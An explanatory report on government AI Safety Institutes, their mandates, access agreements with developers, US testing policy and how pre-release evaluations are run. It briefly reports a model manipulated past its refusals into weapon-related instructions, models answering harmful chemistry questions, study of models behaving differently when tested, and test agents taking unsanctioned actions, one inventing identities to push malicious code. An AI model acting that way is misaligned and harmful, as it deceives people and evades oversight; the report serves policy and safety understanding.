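# What AI Safety Institutes do: research, guidance and the testing of frontier models before release

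## What an AI Safety Institute is and how the first ones came about

An AI Safety Institute is a publicly funded technical body that studies and tests advanced AI for a government. The first two, in the United Kingdom and the United States, date from November 2023, and at least nine other governments, counting the European Union as one, have since set up something similar. The institutes do research and publish guidance, but they are best known for testing the models of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, sometimes before release. Most institutes cannot order a company to do anything.

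*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) found three features common to the British, American and Japanese institutes. They were technical government institutions, had a clear mandate concerning the safety of advanced AI, and had no regulatory powers. That mandate is narrow. According to IAPS, the think tank that published the paper, these bodies have no "catch-all" responsibility for AI in their country. A ministry that handles copyright, school software and chip subsidies along with AI risk would not qualify as an AI Safety Institute.

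### Four basic terms

A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability of its time. The newest paid versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on frontier models. The standard rises as models improve, so a frontier model from 2023 is ordinary today. Governments care about frontier models because nobody fully knows in advance what they can do. *AI Safety Institutes*, a 2024 article on the OECD's policy site OECD.AI, gives three reasons: it is hard to predict how a model will respond to unfamiliar inputs, hard to find the upper limit of its abilities, and easy to extend those abilities later by connecting the model to other tools.

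An *evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. It works much like a driving test, in which the examiner sets standard tasks, scores them, and infers from less than an hour on a few streets how the learner will drive elsewhere. A recent example is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI built in partnership with the American body. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale ran about 30 frontier models on it, and the best answered roughly 67% of the questions correctly. Even when a model recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose, it usually answered anyway.

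*Safeguards* are the measures that stop a model from giving harmful help, such as trained refusals, filters and the monitoring of accounts. They restrict access to dangerous knowledge but leave it in the model. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four experts in London asking a chatbot for the ingredients of an anthrax weapon. The chatbot refused. They then used an algorithm to send it thousands of questions and prompts, and it eventually produced a list of materials and equipment with step-by-step instructions. Testers therefore want to measure both how dangerous a model would be without safeguards and how much effort it takes to get past the ones it has.

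*Pre-deployment testing* means testing a model before its developer releases it to the public. Car makers crash prototypes before a new car goes on sale, when faults are cheaper to fix and nobody has been hurt. Early testing of AI is also important because some developers publish a model's parameters for anyone to download (an *open-weight* model) and cannot recall the copies. A regulator can keep an unsafe car off the road, but governments have largely not built such review systems for AI, as the New York Times notes. An institute normally tests a model because the developer has agreed to it, and the developer decides what to do about the results.

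### Bletchley Park and what followed

The British institute came first. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 brief from the Brussels think tank CFG, traces it to a government taskforce on frontier models that dates from April 2023. The New York Times reports that the political push came from a meeting at 10 Downing Street that year between the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled them saying that AI's abilities were accelerating at a pace that surprised even them. He argued for a public body because companies "can't be left to mark their own homework".

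In November 2023 Sunak hosted a summit of world leaders on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where he announced the UK AI Safety Institute (the UK institute). Its stated mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. Read literally, this is a modest aim, because it commits the institute to investigating and informing the government, and leaves others to act.

The American government announced its own AI Safety Institute in the same month. The institute was later renamed twice and became a "center", so this report calls it *the US centre*. The government placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Department of Commerce's measurement and standards agency, and appointed its leadership in February 2024, the same month Japan appointed the head of its institute.

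The British moved fastest. According to CFG, the UK body published its first progress report 81 days after its founding. By then it had hired people with more than 50 years of combined experience at frontier AI companies and brought the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio onto its advisory board. It was meant to be a "startup within government", modeled on the way Britain had staffed emergency bodies during the pandemic. CFG also reports that some AI companies said they chose to work with the UK institute because it did the best work, not because it was first, though CFG calls this evidence anecdotal.

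Elsewhere, governments mostly gave the role to existing organisations. Singapore used its Digital Trust Centre, which dates from 2022. France paired a computer science institute with a metrology laboratory. The European Commission chose its new AI Office, whose main task was to enforce the EU's AI Act. Canada and South Korea opened institutes in late 2024, after ten countries and the EU had announced an international network of such bodies at a summit in Seoul that May. The New York Times also lists China, India and Australia as having similar institutes. Australia opened its centre in 2026.

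### Three lists of functions

Three descriptions of what AI Safety Institutes do are in circulation, all from 2024, and each lists three functions. The US centre described its own work as testing, guidance and research. The *AI Safety Institutes* article lists evaluation, foundational research and information exchange. This list is often attributed to the OECD, though the article carries a disclaimer that the opinions are its authors' alone. Araujo and colleagues identified research, standards and cooperation.

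| Activity | US centre | *AI Safety Institutes* | Araujo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models | Listed | Listed | Central to all the work, so not a separate function |
| Research | Listed | Listed, as foundational research | Listed |
| Guidance and standards | Listed | Discussed, but not among the three | Listed |
| Sharing information, cooperation | Missing | Listed | Listed |

Only research appears in all three lists, and its meaning varies. In the OECD.AI article, it means foundational work, namely exploratory projects and bringing academics and companies together. IAPS found that research in the first-wave bodies was mostly empirical and problem-oriented, and much of it was about how to run evaluations. Designing a better hacking test therefore counts as research on one list and arguably as evaluation on another.

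The disagreement over testing is mainly about how to classify it. Araujo and colleagues do not count testing as a separate function because they place safety evaluations at the centre of everything an institute does, with research, standards and cooperation feeding into them. Whether or not the functions support one another in that way, "testing plus three supporting activities" describes where the UK and US bodies put their effort better than "three equal functions" does. It fits the French and Canadian bodies much less well.

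The real gaps are in cooperation and guidance. The American list leaves out cooperation, although the US centre was preparing to host the international network in San Francisco that same year. Guidance is missing from the OECD.AI list, although companies' own evaluations, according to the same article, follow no standard approach to quality and consistency. None of the lists limits "testing" to pre-deployment testing, and institutes also test models that are already public. For example, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page features an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that had been available for download since 16 June 2026.

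None of the lists includes approving or blocking a release, or tracking a rival country's AI industry. Such tracking has since become a large part of the American mandate.

### How the weight differs by country

CFG sorted the institutes by research, standard-setting and international coordination. It took these categories from a then-forthcoming IAPS publication, so its agreement with Araujo and colleagues is not independent confirmation. CFG's figures date from 2024, and newer ones exist for Britain and the United States.

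| Body | Main function | Parent body | Budget or staff | Legal power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Testing frontier models, with a large research programme | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | £360m and about 100 staff in May 2026 (The New York Times) | None |
| US | Testing for national security risks; guidelines and voluntary standards | NIST, in the Department of Commerce | About $10m for 2026 (The New York Times) | None; voluntary agreements |
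| Japan | Working out how to design and run evaluations; possible standards | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Unclear in 2024 (CFG) | None |
| Singapore | Testing, safe model design, labelling of AI-made content | Infocomm Media Development Authority | S$50m set-up grant in 2022 (CFG) | None |
| France | Research; new evaluations and the infrastructure to run them | Inria (computer science) and LNE (metrology) | Unclear in 2024 (CFG) | None |
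| Canada | Research | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | C$50m for 2024–2029 (CFG) | None |
| South Korea | Research and evaluation | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | – | None |
| EU AI Office | Enforcing the AI Act; codes of practice | European Commission (DG Connect) | €46.5m set-up funding in 2024 (CFG) | Can demand information and impose sanctions |

The British and American funding figures cover different periods. The US centre's is for a single year, while the UK institute's £360m (about $480m) is almost certainly spread over several, given that it has about 100 staff and pays them at most £145,000 below the most senior level. The British figure is 48 times the American one, so the annual gap is still wide. The US centre's budget is about what it was in 2024/25, when CFG already called its position weak because Congress sets the sum year by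 year.

The EU AI Office is best thought of as a regulator that also does some of an institute's work. CFG says it is not an institute, and it falls outside the first wave as Araujo and colleagues define it. It is the only body in the group with regulatory powers and has the broadest remit, and it took on an institute's duties only after it was set up, when the Seoul network was formed. A company's engineers may be less open with a body that can fine the company, but the *AI Safety Institutes* article points out that the office has legal guarantees of comprehensive access to models, which bodies elsewhere often lack. More than 104 days after its launch, the office still had neither a head for its AI safety unit nor a chief scientist, though this slow start was a problem of 2024 and proves little about the office's design.

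### New names and new mandates

Both founding bodies have since dropped the word "safety" from their names. In February 2025 the British government renamed its body the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes like fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. In practice the change looks small, since much of the institute's later work would also have fitted its old name. In May 2026 The New York Times reported that the institute was working on cyberthreats, chemical and biological weapons and the manipulation of human behaviour, and was also studying whether models notice that they are being tested and act differently.

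The American institute changed more. On 3 June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* describes the new version in its title as "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". Carvao (2025), writing for Harvard's Kennedy School the next day, read the announcement as a move from safety to "secure innovation". Carvao found its language somewhat contradictory because it promised both to uphold national security standards and that those standards would not limit innovators.

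The centre remained inside NIST, as NIST (2025) confirmed to its advisers. Its tasks still included guidelines, voluntary standards and voluntary agreements with developers, according to the list reproduced at the time by SSTI, an American organisation that follows science policy. Its work now also covered competition between states. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* lists assessing the international AI race and how widely people adopt foreign systems among the centre's tasks.

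The centre's third name was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It took this name between 29 September and 12 October 2026, probably near the start of that period. The trade press still used CAISI in July, when Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026) reported that the centre's head had resigned after three months. On 29 September President Trump signed an executive order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" in government usage, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced the same day. By the next afternoon NIST had retitled its general page on AI *Super intelligence*. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) used the name CAISSI on 12 October, and on 28 October FedScoop called the centre "recently renamed".

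According to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026), the order uses "superintelligence" for whatever American law already defines as artificial intelligence, though the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, got 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress. Most writing about AI uses the word for a system far more capable than any human being, but the centre's new name does not mean that it has started studying a different kind of machine.

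Its tasks barely changed either. The current mandate, on NIST's page for the centre, repeats the 2025 one almost word for word with "SI" in place of "AI". It has six points:

- developing guidelines and best practices for security, and helping industry write voluntary standards;
- making voluntary agreements with developers, and leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons;
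- assessing American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign ones and the state of international competition;
- looking for security flaws, hidden backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems;
- coordinating evaluations with the defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies;
- representing American interests abroad, against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and in favour of American dominance of international standards.

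Testing and guidance remain from the 2024 list in recognisable form, but research is reduced to a mention of "collaborative research" in the opening sentence. Cooperation, which the 2024 list omitted, has been added, though its purpose is partly reversed. Araujo and colleagues saw it as a way to connect governments, while the last of the six points is closer to representing a country's trade interests abroad. The US centre still works with its counterparts, and NIST reports a joint exercise with the UK institute. But the network announced in Seoul has also dropped "safety" from its name and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science.

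In 2024 IAPS recorded the criticism that institutes had specialised too much and were neglecting national competitiveness and innovation, as well as fairness and bias. The US government has since fully addressed the complaint about competitiveness and innovation, and the UK government has excluded fairness and bias from its institute's remit.

It is less clear who directs the US centre than what its tasks are. After the resignation in July, the director of NIST took over as acting head. In October Reuters, citing The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and to the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage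 the centre, so even then its place in the Commerce Department did not reliably show who was running it.

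## How institutes get access to models before release

An institute that cannot order developers to hand over unreleased models depends on their cooperation. Leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, first promised to work with governments on testing new models before and after release at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) note in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* that governments separately named evaluations as a key component of AI governance in the summit's declaration. The developers' promise was political and did not specify what testers would receive or when, so each institute had to settle those points with each company.

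### From a promise to written agreements

The US centre got its first written agreements about ten months later. On 29 August 2024, NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI and another with Anthropic. A memorandum of understanding records what two parties intend to do and usually isn't legally enforceable. Under these two, the centre would get access to major new models before and after release, and do joint research with each company on measuring and reducing risks. It also planned to suggest safety improvements, working closely with the UK institute.

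Companies have their own reasons to sign. In the podcast *Christina Knight on AI Safety Institutes and Testing Frontier AI Models* (Frazier, Knight and Patja, 2025), Knight, a former policy adviser at the centre, said that the centre can help a developer find a risk early and that no developer wants to release a model and then face a huge backlash.

On 5 May 2026 NIST announced three more agreements, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. NIST also wrote that the parties to the older partnerships had renegotiated them to reflect the Commerce Secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, a spokesperson confirmed that the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were continuing under updated memoranda. Which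 clauses changed is not public, but the stated purpose now went beyond the safety feedback the centre offered in 2024. The 2026 agreements were also meant to give the government a clear picture of AI capabilities and of international competition.

By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. That total combines tests from before and after release, so it gives little indication of how often the centre gets early access.

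Less is public about the terms on which the UK institute gets its models. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament on 8 July 2026 that the institute already received pre-deployment access to recent core frontier models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. "Core" is vague, and a company could withhold a specialised or experimental model without contradicting him. Narayan did not list Microsoft or xAI, which have signed agreements with the US. Hurel and colleagues say the UK institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, again without separating released models from unreleased ones.

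### What the agreements cover

Most of what outsiders know about the five American agreements comes from NIST's short announcements. They leave large gaps.

| Term | What NIST has disclosed | What is not public |
|---|---|---|
| Models | "Major new models" (2024); models that are not yet publicly available (2026) | What counts as major, and who decides |
| Timing | Access before release, and again afterwards | How many days or weeks before |
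| Form of access | Developers "frequently" supply versions with reduced or no safeguards | Whether testers see the model's reasoning, may train it further, or hold its weights |
| Testers | The centre's staff; evaluators from other agencies may join | How the centre vets them and how many may see a model |
| Setting | The agreements allow testing in classified environments | Which models have gone there |
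| Confidentiality | Nothing specific | Which trade secrets the terms protect, and how long testers may keep data |
| Results | The centre gives the developer feedback | Who may publish, and whether the company can review or veto the text |
| Refusal | The agreements are voluntary | How a company withdraws, and whether anything follows if it does |

The quality of a test probably depends most on the form of access. A tester who can only type questions into the ordinary product sees what a customer sees. A version with reduced safeguards shows what the model could do for someone who had got past its refusals. Visible reasoning, the text a model generates while working through a problem, can show whether a wrong answer was accidental or deliberate. Fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further, lets testers check whether a few hundred examples would bring out an ability the model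 does not normally show. A tester who has the weights, the numbers that make up the model, can do all of this without asking the developer again.

The only access NIST has confirmed is to versions with reduced safeguards, which it says companies "frequently" provide. That is still a substantial concession from the companies, since it gives a government the most dangerous form of a product that nobody else can buy. NIST has not named the cases in which they don't provide these versions.

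### What each kind of access puts at risk

Developers worry about theft, because anyone who steals a model's weights has the whole product, whether they took them from the company or from an outside evaluator. Hurel and colleagues mapped such risks for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, drawing on three workshops in late 2025 and 39 experts in all. Google supported the project. The paper covers private evaluators of closed models, whose weights the developer keeps to itself, and leaves out government testers. Most of the risks it describes also apply to government testers, because their computers can leak in the same ways.

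The paper distinguishes three levels of access. At the *black-box* level, the tester sends prompts, reads the outputs and gets basic documentation. *Grey-box* access adds some of the model's inner workings, such as its raw reasoning or the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word, and may include permission to fine-tune it. *White-box* access gives the tester everything, including the weights, the training data and the developer's internal findings.

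Deeper access makes for better tests. Casper and others (2024), cited in the RUSI paper, found that black-box testers can try only a limited number of inputs, that their choice of inputs skews the result, and that they may misjudge why the model behaved as it did.

The paper then rates eight kinds of access against a list of security dangers. A "high" rating means the access is a primary route for an attack that would be much harder without it.

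| Kind of access | What the tester can do | Dangers rated high |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | Question the model and read its answers | Bypassing safeguards |
| Internals, read only | Inspect the weights and the signals inside the running model | Theft of the model; accidental leaks |
| Internals, with changes | Fine-tune the model or alter its safety controls | Tampering; bypassing safeguards; real-world misuse; access that outlasts the test |
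| Configuration | Read the developer's standing instructions and settings | None |
| Training data | Study what the model learned from | A rival rebuilding its abilities; accidental leaks |
| Evaluation results | Read the developer's own test findings | Accidental leaks |
| Tools and connections | Let the model run code and reach other systems | Access that outlasts the test |
| Computing infrastructure | Work with the servers that run the model | Stolen credentials; access that outlasts the test |

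The paper describes these ratings as indicative, and they rest more on expert judgement than on counted incidents, but the general pattern is believable. Permission to change a model is the riskiest kind of access because a hidden alteration could reach every later user. Asking a model ordinary questions is among the safest, though the paper still rates the risk of theft as medium because a patient attacker can collect enough answers to train a copy.

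The matrix has no separate row for a version of the model with reduced safeguards, the one special form of access that the US centre is known to get. This access probably belongs with prompts and outputs, but a stolen password to such a model would be far more useful to an attacker than one to the public product, because the developer has already removed safeguards that the attacker would otherwise have to bypass.

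In February 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, leaked onto the file-sharing network BitTorrent. The paper's remedies for such leaks are mostly standard computer security measures. Developers can keep the weights in sealed hardware that prevents export, set credentials to expire automatically, and log every session. Contracts can also require testers to destroy their data afterwards and report any dangerous capability within a fixed number of hours.

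The paper concentrates on human attackers and mostly sets aside misbehaviour by the model itself. About two months later, between 25 and 28 July 2026, the UK institute ran 122 cyber tests with agents built on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. eWeek reports that the agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs. One agent invented online identities and tried to persuade the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code. The attempt failed and the institute found no real-world harm. The testers had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters to measure the models' full ability, which is also why they ask for deep access in general. A developer weighing a request for a version with reduced safeguards now has to consider that the model itself might misuse the tester's tools, as well as the risk that someone might steal the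 model and misuse it.

### Classified testing and the TRAINS Taskforce

Some tests require knowledge that a standards agency does not have. For example, evaluating a chatbot's answer about a nuclear device requires knowing the correct answer, and governments keep much of this information secret. Companies mostly cannot run such tests themselves, which gives them another reason to work with a government body.

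The American solution is the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which NIST announced on 20 November 2024 in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. The US centre chairs the taskforce. Its first members came from the Pentagon and its National Security Agency (NSA), the homeland security department and its cyber agency CISA, the National Institutes of Health, and the energy department, which brought in ten national laboratories. By May 2026, experts from more than ten agencies were taking part. They cover nuclear, chemical and biological security, cyberattacks, critical infrastructure and conventional weapons. They design new tests, assess risks and carry out red-teaming, or attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses.

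The centre is industry's main point of contact in the government, and specialists from other agencies can join an evaluation through it. Its mandate is to lead unclassified evaluations. When a test moves into a classified setting, the work presumably passes to agencies with cleared staff and buildings, although NIST has not explained how they divide it.

Testers can ask better questions in a classified test, but the results are harder to use. The developer's engineers may lack the clearance to see exactly what went wrong, and outside researchers cannot check the method. Both problems grew in June 2026, when the government made a classified test central to a new system.

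### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which deals mainly with cybersecurity, on 2 June 2026. Two months earlier, Anthropic had announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, reprints the order with comments by its researchers in *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

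Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to build two things. It required them only to consult the Commerce Department, which houses the US centre, through the director of NIST. Daniel Remler of CNAS called it "a mystery" that the centre was not at least a co-lead, given its experience.

The first was a classified benchmark of hacking ability, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models cross it. James Sanders, also of CNAS, found the secrecy unusual, because evaluators often hide their test questions but routinely publish their methods and results. Sanders also pointed out that a threshold that rises as models improve covers only the current leaders, while a fixed one covers more developers as the technology spreads. A classified process lets the government choose between the two without explaining why.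 The law firm Ropes & Gray told clients that, as a result, a developer may not know in advance whether its model qualifies.

Under a voluntary framework, a company can ask whether a model it is developing counts as covered. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". It can also help the government choose those partners, who get the model early partly so that they can secure critical infrastructure.

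The 30 days therefore end at the first outside release, which may come well before the public launch. If a company planned to give a model to selected banks on 1 October and to everyone else on 1 November, the government could have it from 1 September. An earlier draft allowed 90 days. According to Michelle Nie of CNAS, some industry officials found that too burdensome, and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, reportedly persuaded the president to withdraw the draft at the last moment.

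The order has two gaps. It covers only hacking ability, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen does not qualify on that ground. It also covers only models that a company plans to release. Developers use their strongest models internally, including for research, and Sanders warned that the rule could encourage them to use models internally more and release them less.

### The framework nobody can read

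The agencies finished the framework on time. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) reported on 3 August that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. An official confirmed to CBS News that the framework was final but gave no details of its contents (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The next day the White House presented the framework to a group of companies that also included Meta and Nvidia. According to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), the companies agreed to the arrangement.

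The public knows about the text only through people who attended or heard about those meetings. According to Axios' *Scoop*, the framework defines a covered model as a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either phrase. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment, only a limited number of government employees can use it, and detailed logs record who did. Hurel and colleagues recommend much the same controls. Several agencies take part in the review, with no single office in charge.

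Officials also reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible, since an early version may behave differently from the one customers get. But testing this late leaves a company much less time to fix any serious problem before launch.

The framework excludes open models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. Excluding foreign open models makes some sense. In *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026), Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy says the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Kimi K3 or Qwen, two advanced Chinese open models. It relies on companies wanting the American government's goodwill, which Chinese laboratories have little reason to seek.

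It is harder to defend for American open models, since nobody can recall them after release. Open-source developers also had little chance to make their case, because the White House largely left them out of the preview, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). A coalition of groups from the left and the right has asked for the framework to be published. The White House had still not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, or by 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unknown. That list includes whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments, which matters a great deal in London.

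### How voluntary the order has been

Under section 3(c), the order cannot be read as the basis for any mandatory licence or pre-clearance. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, and the public lost access to both. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes this step as a forced removal. In the more specific account in Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, the department told Anthropic to bar foreign nationals, and the company withdrew the models because it could not reliably do so. A small group of approved cyber defenders later regained access to Mythos.

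OpenAI came next, releasing GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June. It said the government had asked for a limited start. On 8 July the administration reportedly cleared a broad launch. By early September the government had also reviewed OpenAI's Astra, the first model the company rated "critical" for cyber capability. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Axios that the review was voluntary but that "we of course did it" (*Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, 2026).

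The progressive Center for American Progress concludes that the United States now has a licensing system in all but name. *What Should Be Done* (2026), published in June by the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reaches the same conclusion. Both are right about the pressure on developers, and their agreement across political lines makes the charge harder to dismiss, but the evidence that the order itself is to blame is weaker. The framework did not exist when the government restricted Fable, Mythos and GPT-5.6. In Anthropic's case, the legal force came from export control law, which the Commerce Department could have used without any order. Anthropic was also already in a dispute with the Pentagon, which had designated it a supply-chain risk after it declined to allow its models to be used for "all lawful purposes".

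A company deciding whether to take part would probably not care much about the distinction, because it has seen what happened to a competitor. Reddy adds two incentives in the order's design. Taking part gives a company a say in who gets early access, and because the benchmark is classified, asking the government is the only way to find out whether a model is covered. Reddy also describes the opposite case, in which a developer declines, betting that the government will not escalate. No major American developer has publicly tried that since June.

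It is still unclear how the order fits with the US centre's own agreements. Those agreements are with five named companies and continue after release, and the centre's mandate includes biological and chemical weapons. The order deals with hacking, covers only closed models and stops at 30 days. AlgeriaTech, citing The Next Web, reports that the centre's technical staff ran the GPT-5.6 review under the June order, and that the US government had the names of roughly 20 organisations before they could use the model. This account is second-hand, and the centre could equally have tested the model under its existing agreement with OpenAI. If it is correct, the centre still does much of the work under the order but no longer leads it.

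The separation may soon matter little. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) reported in November that the centre's staff now answered to the White House.

### Access as a legal duty

The European Union has gone furthest towards making access compulsory. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to evaluate those models for dangerous capabilities and test them against attack. Companies that sign the more detailed code of practice also commit to giving independent outside evaluators enough access, time and resources. Where appropriate, this includes access to the model's internals and to versions without safeguards.

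Article 92 of the Act also allows the AI Office to evaluate a model itself, either to check compliance or to investigate a systemic risk. The Office can request access through an interface or by other technical means, including access to the source code. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Office can use this power when it has a reason to investigate, but companies do not have to submit every new model for evaluation before release. The voluntary American and British arrangements therefore provide more access before release.

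Knight describes a South Korean law, due to take effect in 2026, that makes the country's institute responsible for evaluating models and leaves enforcement to others. Under such a law, an institute can benefit from a legal duty without becoming the enforcer.

In Britain, Narayan defended the voluntary system in July but told Parliament that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach. eWeek points out that a law would have to define whether testers get the bare model or the full agent, with its tools, passwords and internet connection. The July incidents illustrated this problem, because the same model can be harmless on its own but able to break into a company as a full agent.

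In the United States, a president could not lawfully impose a compulsory scheme without a new law or existing statutory power, as Just Security points out, and the courts would quickly stop an attempt that had neither. The order may still have made such a law easier to write. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* notes that a mandatory system would need an official way to measure when a model has become dangerous, and the government is now building one.

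Members of Congress have made three major proposals, none of which is law. Transformer compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and allow the government to block dangerous models. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would station government evaluators inside the companies. Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is lighter and sets no binding federal safety standards.

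The best argument for voluntary access is that it is already in place. Altman first testified to Congress in 2023 and expected a "basic framework" to follow, but in September 2026 he was still waiting for one. In the meantime, the US centre had signed agreements with five companies and completed dozens of evaluations. Voluntary terms are also quicker to change, which NIST says was a deliberate aim when they were drafted in 2026. A legal right to access does not settle the details. The European code promises "sufficient" access, but Hurel and colleagues note that nobody has agreed what that means, so European evaluators may end up negotiating the same clauses as the American ones.

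Supporters of a legal requirement mostly worry that a company will one day refuse to take part. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS thinks the voluntary arrangement can work but doubts that it can last. Chilukuri calls it untenable for national security to depend on the goodwill of firms that build the equivalent of cyber weapons and can choose whether to involve the government. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, wants mandatory incident reporting and more visibility into companies' internal use of models, which Executive Order 14409 does not cover.

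The Center for American Progress is concerned instead about the government's own behaviour. It argues that secret, informal rules could let a president hold back one company's model and approve a rival's without anyone outside knowing. It accepts that the executive may sometimes need to restrict a model, but wants Congress to require public disclosure and provide for court review and a possible congressional override. This seems the strongest case for legislation after the events of 2026, because it applies even when companies cooperate. The large developers have been cooperating, but the public still cannot find out what they agreed to.

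Neither approach solves the problem of foreign open models. An American law could punish Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, for what it does in the American market, but it could not make the company give its next model to an American laboratory before posting the weights online.

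## How a pre-deployment test is carried out

An institute has an unreleased model for only a limited time, so much of the work on a test has to happen before the model arrives. By then the testers should have chosen the risks, written the tasks and measured how people and older models do on them. The fullest general account of the procedure is AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the UK institute published in October 2024. (AISI is the institute's abbreviation under both its old name and its new one.)

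### Choosing the model and the risks

AISI focuses on models likely to match or beat the best existing ones. To identify them before testing, staff have used the amount of computation used to train a model as a rough guide. AISI concedes that this method could miss other systems that pose a risk. An obvious example would be a small model trained mainly on biological data.

Ideally AISI would test at several points in a model's life, since its abilities can grow after release.

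In 2024 AISI chose what to test based on how much harm each risk could do and whether a government could contribute something useful. It chose chemical and biological misuse, cyberattacks, autonomous action, manipulation and other effects on society, and the strength of safeguards.

### From a threat to a task

Testers can't have a model attack a real power station to see whether it succeeds, so they start with a *risk model*, a written account of how the harm would come about. It covers the attacker, what they already know, the steps the plan requires, and which of those steps stop most people today. The testers then try to measure how much the AI model helps with the difficult steps.

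An attack on a company might involve getting into the network, finding the valuable machines, stealing passwords and copying the data. Testers can turn each step into a task with a definite answer. AISI often uses *capture-the-flag* challenges, a format from hacking competitions in which the agent has to find a "flag", usually a random string of characters, hidden in a target computer. An agent is very unlikely to guess the string, so software can score the attempt.

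The wording of a task depends on the kind of attacker testers have in mind. If they are worried about novices, prompts written by experts would give misleading results, so AISI suggests taking prompts from recorded conversations between inexperienced users and AI systems. The tasks also have to cover the whole risk model, because AISI found that a model's performance can vary greatly from one kind of hacking to another.

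Some steps are too dangerous to test directly, so testers use a harmless substitute that needs similar skills. This is probably the weakest part of the process, because if the substitute is easier or harder than the real step, even an accurate score will mislead. AISI relies on outside specialists to check how closely the substitute resembles the real step.

AISI also wanted to decide in advance which results would cross a danger threshold, but in 2024 this was still a goal. Without such a threshold, testers can report how capable a model is, but someone else has to judge whether it is too capable.

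Since the most thorough tests are slow, AISI described three tiers, in which worrying results from quick tests trigger longer ones.

| Tier | What testers do | What triggers it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated question sets and agent tasks in many areas | The start of testing | A few days; 1–2 weeks with quality checks and reporting |
| Standard | Hand-tuned prompts and tools, new attacks on safeguards, some work by outside experts | A relevant rise in ability over earlier models | 1–2 weeks |
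| Elevated | Extensive probing by experts, sometimes a study with human participants | A large jump, or worrying standard results | Several weeks |

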